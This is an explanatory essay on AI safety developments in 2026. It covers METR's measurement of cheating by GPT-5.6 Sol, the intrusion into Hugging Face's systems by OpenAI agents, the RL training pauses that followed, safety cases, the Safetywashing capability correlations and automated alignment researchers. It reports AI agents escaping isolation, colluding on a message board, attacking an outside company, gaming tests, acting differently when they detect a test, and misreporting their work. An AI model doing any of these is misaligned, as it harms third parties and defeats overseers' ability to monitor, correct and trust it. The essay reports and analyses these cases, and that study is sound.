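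In many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions became more frequent or stayed at a similarly high rate. However, the researchers found no misaligned behaviour when they ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study of reward hacking. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because successful reward hacking remained very rare in the part of o3's training that OpenAI examined. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn the habit that had spread in Anthropic's model.

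*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Hobbhahn about Apollo's work, describes an experiment on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When the researchers removed passages from the model's chain of thought that suggested it was in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased. The misbehaviour decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Good results in a safety test may therefore partly reflect the model's belief that it is being tested.

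Alignment training did not reliably stop models from recognising tests. Hobbhahn reports that some of the training Apollo and OpenAI used against covert behaviour at least doubled models' awareness of being tested. This training was a form of deliberative alignment, which begins by selecting examples of reasoning. Awareness rose even though the researchers had excluded every example that mentioned being in a test.

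OpenAI's figures compare o3 at the end of the capability training it studied with the version it released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A log with values that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A quiz where a high score would prevent the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI could not tell whether the model in the first row had stopped considering how its work would be judged or had only stopped writing about it, so the result may not be the success for alignment training that it appears to be. In the second scenario, both measures became worse. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about feedback may be so useful for earning reward that large-scale RL will tend to favour it in any sufficiently capable model. This is still a hypothesis, though OpenAI saw the same increase in more recent RL runs.

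### Three horizons for one model

Cheating now makes it hard even to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent research group, tests AI agents on software tasks and estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

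| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If METR leaves out the five cheating attempts, the rate is 40 per cent, but only five tasks remain. None of these rules gives the right answer. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do.

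The problem is worst for long tasks, where METR has little data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

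METR's result does not establish that RL caused the cheating, because METR did not compare versions of the model with different amounts of RL. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Companies have commercial reasons to fix this kind of cheating, because a faked result from a coding agent is useless to the customer. They have less reason to care whether a model has become honest or just better at avoiding detection. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought. METR wrote that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might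 have learned to evade monitoring. Checking for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before release.

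## The training runs paused in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating METR had measured in June, but an unreleased research model of similar size did most of the damage. Over the next few weeks OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some RL training for safety reasons.

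### What the agents wanted

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and then entered Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

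Early accounts described ordinary cheating, with Fortune (2026) writing in late July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They found, however, that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

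OpenAI calls this a failed case of metagaming. Its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

The incident is relevant to Turner's dispute with Cohen and colleagues over whether trained systems seek reward. The agents that attacked an unrelated company to learn how their work was scored look more like Cohen and colleagues' planner than like Turner's robot, whose goal is to put rubbish away. But some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others cheat. An agent pursuing only its own score would not have volunteered. A few agents read the message board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to take part.

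OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to RL. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

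OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim because their inquiry did not cover the earlier events in training. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs.

Better monitoring might have stopped the attack without any change to the training. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The company already had software that checked models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before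 the breach.

### The August pauses

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it had a second reason for caution. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

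On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while researchers did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still held back.

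By then OpenAI required closer monitoring of all RL training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored model, so 1,000 GPU-hours of generating answers would need about 200 more for the monitors. This is an alignment tax in the form of extra computing rather than lower test scores.

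The restrictions also delayed alignment research, which ran on the same infrastructure. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It thought RL had helped to cause the faults it was trying to correct, but many of the remedies it planned also relied on RL. They included rewarding a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training environments that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents.

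On 30 July, Anthropic also reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside tester's misconfigured environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company then paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a task together with the software that runs and scores it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which its models run. Most of the RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

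Anthropic had also interrupted RL twice before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because its staff were producing them faster than they could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as reward hacking or broken tasks.

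| When | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Mythos Preview's RL run, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training discarded |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to RL environments | About a month |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Not stated |
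| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some longer |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

Anthropic suspects that checking its environments prevented worse incidents and that gaps in the checking contributed to those that occurred. Its main evidence is that a model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments went on to attack outside systems in simulations. This supports a link between reward hacking and reckless behaviour but does not establish what caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It expects reward hacking in RL to become harder to reduce as models improve.

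### September's halt and the shelved model

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a network setting that staff had misconfigured. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, agents regained internet access on the 8th, but OpenAI's security staff did not uncover their activity until an alert on the 19th. The new monitoring was faster, but the isolation it was meant to back up had failed again.

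OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November, says the halt lasted 11 days. Training therefore presumably resumed in early October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's current conditions for training such models. The models have no live internet access during training and must pass a safety review before the next stage of development. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems so that staff can find gaps in the isolation. IT之家 reports that staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds from a central control room, without relying on each project to build its own off switch.

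OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the new version was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also reportedly worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model was not among those whose training it had paused.

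The decision came after OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, on 1 September. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards had tried to attack surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra had never done so. OpenAI ran these simulations itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even if the improvement was real, it did not carry over fully to the next version. OpenAI hopes to keep the same base model and train it further with RL, so it evidently thinks different training could correct the faults.

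### A safety case before each run

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for decisions to develop or release advanced AI systems, and defined development to include training.

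In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account of what the documents should cover:

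- **Alignment training.** Developers use AI agents and human reviewers to find and repair faulty RL environments, and check how often the model reasons about being tested.
- **Containment.** They secure both the isolated systems where the model runs and the infrastructure around them, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** They show that their monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

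Someone other than the document's author then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

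An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in May. Under these rules, that discovery could have led OpenAI to stop the research model's training before the attack, provided that the team's report reached the people responsible for the safety case. The plan offers weaker protection against business incentives. The people with vetoes are OpenAI's own executives, who also answer for its products, and the reviewers with access to the case include an internal oversight committee but no outside regulator. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of a finished model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it did not claim they matched those of older industries.

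### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's guidelines also say that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to hide its plans from monitors.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at an impossible task. In two it admits failure and scores 0. In the third it writes out a plan to cheat and carries it out. In the fourth it cheats in the same way but does not mention this in its reasoning. Successful cheating scores 1 unless the grader notices, and the grader can notice only by reading the plan. The group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1 then gives these advantages, where a positive number makes an attempt more likely in future:

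| Attempt | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Admits failure (two attempts) | −0.58 | −1 |
| Cheats after writing out a plan | −0.58 | +1 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | +1.73 | +1 |

When the grader reads the model's reasoning, training favours only cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal. If the grader can't see the reasoning, training favours hidden and open cheating equally, so it doesn't push the model to hide its plans, and people or separate monitors can read those plans and repair the task. Withholding the reasoning from the grader preserves evidence of cheating but doesn't reduce the cheating itself, so OpenAI also wants developers to fix faulty tasks and penalise hacks that show up in a model's actions.

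A monitor creates the same problem if its verdict affects reward. Anthropic modified the monitor in its RL environments so that training would not encourage models to evade it. Companies can also break this rule by accident, as Anthropic did when it trained on chains of thought.

### Who should slow down

Anthropic distinguishes between a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, as in the pauses, and an industry agreeing on a pace. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that called for more industry coordination, and the company wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for it as soon as possible. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry,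 and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offered a more modest standard in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. She considered OpenAI's August pause a good sign. Axios pointed out that nothing guaranteed the companies would take enough time, and that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left.

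ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a product without an agreement, but it is weaker evidence that companies will do so when delay becomes expensive and rivals carry on.

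InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, says OpenAI described its pause as harmful to its competitive position and complained that it could not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident.

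Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in those safeguards grew. The proposal came hours after Amodei presented ideas for legislation on the pace of development. It did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

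OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious for a rule that would cover RL, because a limit based on the perplexity of R1-Zero's pretrained model would not have reflected any of the mathematical ability it gained from RL.

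## Attempts to separate safety progress from capability progress

OpenAI's proposed limits depend on a reliable measure of capability. Some safety researchers had wanted such a measure since 2022, to check whether their own projects were making AI more capable.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety research should improve safety relative to general capability, which includes accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and planning. They expect more capability to have mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent system can avoid some accidents but can also do more damage if it has the wrong goals or a malicious user. They want safety researchers to make improvements that would not have happened anyway, since many other people already work on capability.

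### Judging a project by the rule

Under this rule, a research team measures its method twice. It first checks how much the method improves a safety metric, then how much it changes something that tracks general capability, such as an agent's reward in Atari games or a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Safety metrics often rise as models improve, so the team also has to allow for the gain it would expect from capability alone. A simple way to write the comparison is

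$$D=\Delta s-k\,\Delta c$$

In the formula D = Δs − kΔc, Δs is the gain in the safety metric, Δc is the gain in capability, and k is the safety gain that usually comes with one point of capability. Suppose image classifiers usually get half a point better at spotting unfamiliar inputs for each point of accuracy they gain. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 points of detection has D = 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, because that much accuracy usually brings the same gain in detection. A method that adds 3 points of detection without changing accuracy has D = 3. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest that cautious researchers follow a stricter version and try to keep Δc close to zero.

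In a checklist for authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a project advances tasks that capability researchers already work on, and whether it helps with general goals such as helpfulness, planning or following clear instructions. Training a chat assistant with RLHF does both. They use such training as an example of a safety goal that predictably also improves capabilities, since users prefer smarter models. They would rather researchers taught models lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, and worked on honesty instead of accuracy.

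Measurements of RLHF are less clear. Anthropic's 2022 tests of large models suggest that a team applying the rule could report a capability gain or no gain, depending on whether its prompts included solved examples. Neither result would reflect the investment that ChatGPT attracted, which was the main subject of Habryka and Christiano's dispute.

### A capability score from twelve tests

Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped apply the idea to safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether popular ones measure anything distinct from capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

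They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}w_jB_{ij},\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12}w_j^2=1$$

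B_ij is the rescaled result of model i on test j, and w_j is the test's weight. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.289, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score 12/√12, or about 3.46. In the study, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results.

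Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table takes five models from the study and gives them invented ranks on a safety test.

| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety rank | d² |
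|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma-1.1 2B | −4.07 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Two adjacent models have swapped ranks, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. If Llama-3 70B instead came last on safety and the other four each moved up a place, Σd² would be 20 and ρ would be 0. One unusual model can change the result greatly in a group of five but has much less influence in a group of 26.

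### Which benchmarks follow capability

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 0.815. The average correlation among their capability tests was 0.675. They counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. In the table below, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
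|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
| Resisting older text attacks | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.82; 0.66 |
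| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or hacking | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not. They offer this distinction tentatively, because they think researchers should measure how closely each benchmark tracks capability instead of guessing from its subject.

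Two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, illustrate why. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p_c is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is 99 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The second model gets the better Brier score even though it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while the square root of the first term alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

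### What the correlations can establish

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that scaling up models will not solve. This is sensible if greater capability will improve the other safety properties enough, but a rank correlation cannot establish that. If five successively more capable models answered truthfully 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 per cent of the time, the rank correlation (ρ) between capability and truthfulness would be 1, but the best model would still fail to answer truthfully 42 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues also examined how steeply scores rose with capability, which helps, but even after a steep rise, scores may be too low for use in a hospital or power station.

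A correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular method does to one model. Companies that spend the most on pretraining may also spend the most on safety training, which would make capability and safety scores rise together even if neither caused the other. Researchers can avoid this by holding the model fixed and changing only the safety method. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work but expect people to stop doing it once a benchmark becomes popular, as they say happened with tests on corrupted images. That is a good reason to distrust a company's headline safety score, but a weaker reason to avoid a whole area of research.

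A weakness in Ren and colleagues' case against scalable oversight is that it relies on models' own scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. GPQA was created to test whether experts could get truthful information from an AI that knew more than they did. Such an experiment measures whether the expert reaches the right answer with the model's help. A model's own score measures its knowledge of science, so the high correlation with general capabilities is unsurprising. Ren and colleagues are more convincing when they complain that researchers use "scalable oversight" as a label for work that simply raises scores in mathematics.

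They also acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation close to zero. The correlations for dangerous knowledge are strongly negative because the benchmark tests knowledge and reverses the sign of the score. A company could score well by releasing a very ignorant model, but dangerous knowledge is still worth measuring.

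Later studies have used different tests, so they extend the analysis more than they replicate it. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency to choose dangerous actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The study used those ratings to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark. Researchers evidently still disagree about whether human preference measures capability or alignment.

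*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent safety benchmarks across 18 models. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, too low for the researchers to infer a common "safety factor". An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm, disappeared when the researchers expanded from a small group of models to all 18. Anyone ranking models by overall safety would therefore have to decide which kinds of safety matter most.

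### Correlation as a condition of funding

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes that a regulator arrange cooperation between AI companies, charge them for the resulting acceleration and spend the proceeds on alignment research. The regulator would fund only projects whose correlation with capability, by Ren and colleagues' measure, was below a set limit.

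Kapelko's model treats the correlation ρ as the share of funding that leaks into capability. Safety can outpace capability only if

$$\rho<\rho_{\rm crit}=\frac{\tau\Gamma\alpha}{\tau\Gamma\alpha+L^*\kappa}$$

Extra safety funding cannot help if the share that leaks into capability work is above a certain limit, because it then speeds up capability too much. The limit depends on five quantities. Money that reaches safety work has efficiency α, and money that leaks has efficiency κ. Γ measures how far AI is from the point where companies would rush to deploy it, L* is the safety progress still needed, and τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment. If τΓα and L*κ are equal, the limit is 0.5. If L* then doubles, the limit falls to one third.

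The mathematics is clear, but a correlation cannot be treated as a share of funding. Ren and colleagues calculate it for a benchmark by comparing dozens of existing models, whereas a funder must judge a project that may not have a method yet. Kapelko admits that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has no accepted test of this kind. Applicants could also engage in a form of reward hacking by choosing a benchmark with a low correlation without changing their research. Ren and colleagues had already attributed some safetywashing to grant applications.

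### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

The rule conflicts with the strategy of companies that build frontier models partly to study them. Anthropic's researchers had already defended that strategy by arguing that results from small models could mislead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that frontier models now help to develop their successors, so alignment research may fall behind unless it gets similar help.

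Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems need no advance in capability, and that safety researchers can wait for others to make the advances they do need. They also doubt that a well-meaning company could reliably stay far ahead of its rivals. Even if it could, they think it might reduce risk more by spending the same resources directly on safety.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Suppose a new generation of models appears every 12 months, and a company that wants better models to study shortens this to nine. Over four generations, safety researchers lose a year. A study that takes ten months will no longer finish before the next generation arrives. The company gets strong models sooner, but everyone else has less time to find each generation's faults. Christiano argues that a year of safety work is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous. This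 could justify some early acceleration, but only if developers later slow down or have saved time for the final stage.

The reply is less convincing about access. The worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models and training runs that outsiders could not examine. Researchers inside a frontier company can study such faults before release. But this supports letting safety researchers into the companies that already train these models, which does not require anyone to build stronger ones sooner.

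### What the automated researchers achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes a test of AI agents as alignment researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Groups of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct one fault at a time in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten faults included deception, flattery and reward hacking.

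Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received scores from a separate evaluator. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours, learning from the other agents' results. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

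For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that training had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.75 of the gap to 1, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 closes 0.2. Chen and colleagues combined benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, here √(0.75 × 0.2), or about 0.39. A method's combined score was zero if at least one benchmark did not improve.

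According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. They also improved results on tests that the agents had not seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage because it compares their best methods with the average human method. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception was 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

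The full comparison covered seven faults and 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' reported score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck also inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore present the study as evidence for dividing the work, with agents searching for methods and people refining them. Starting the agents from human ideas did not clearly improve their results.

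The agents had to preserve general capability, but the check was weak. It rejected a method only when a score fell by more than the likely sampling error, so it could miss an 11-point drop. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The tests shared the same prompts and some shared a target model, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, but it still points to an alignment tax.

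The methods showed little sign of making the target models more capable. The agents are a separate concern, because they could use the same loop of proposing, training and testing to raise scores on a mathematics benchmark, and Anthropic has published the software. Chen and colleagues expect that this kind of automation may improve alignment more slowly than capability, because capability gives quicker and easier feedback.

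Outsiders could have done much of this work, because running an agent cost about $4 an hour and the target models were small. In a second experiment, which did need a frontier company, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, while the released model closed 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 had optimised against the same kind of automated audit that produced its score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive RL on other tasks. This is a serious omission, given how often RL environments had reinforced misbehaviour in 2026.

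The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases they re-ran the same model hoping for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases they copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the evaluation, and that the study covers only faults for which tests already exist.

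### Better alignment and higher stakes

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. But he does not think this improvement has kept up with the rising stakes. If a model fails half as often but each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm still rises by 50 per cent.

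Barak presents these views as intuitions, and his graphs contain no data. Anthropic's review of its 2026 incidents offers some support for the trend. The company found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common in successive production models, and it suspects that better training environments were responsible. If so, alignment improved alongside capability because developers worked on both, and a company that stopped working on alignment could not expect the same result.

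In March 2026, Barak wrote that one of his main reasons for hope was that models showed little significant scheming or collusion, so developers could have models monitor one another. Four months later, OpenAI's agents worked together against Hugging Face. Other models may still make useful monitors, but developers can no longer assume that models won't collude. Barak also disagrees with people who would leave the remaining work to automated researchers. He expects alignment to need repeated experiments and much more computing power, while companies keep deploying models.

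### Obedient models and malicious users

Even successful alignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a model that follows its user's wishes more reliably is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. InstructGPT, for example, wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to.

Suppose training raises the share of requests that a model carries out properly from 60 to 95 per cent. Honest users get fewer failures, but malicious users also succeed more often. If developers also train the model to refuse nine out of ten malicious requests, malicious users succeed only 9.5 per cent of the time. The effect on misuse depends on how well these refusals withstand attempts to bypass or remove them. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks. Fine-tuning can also remove a downloadable model's refusals altogether.

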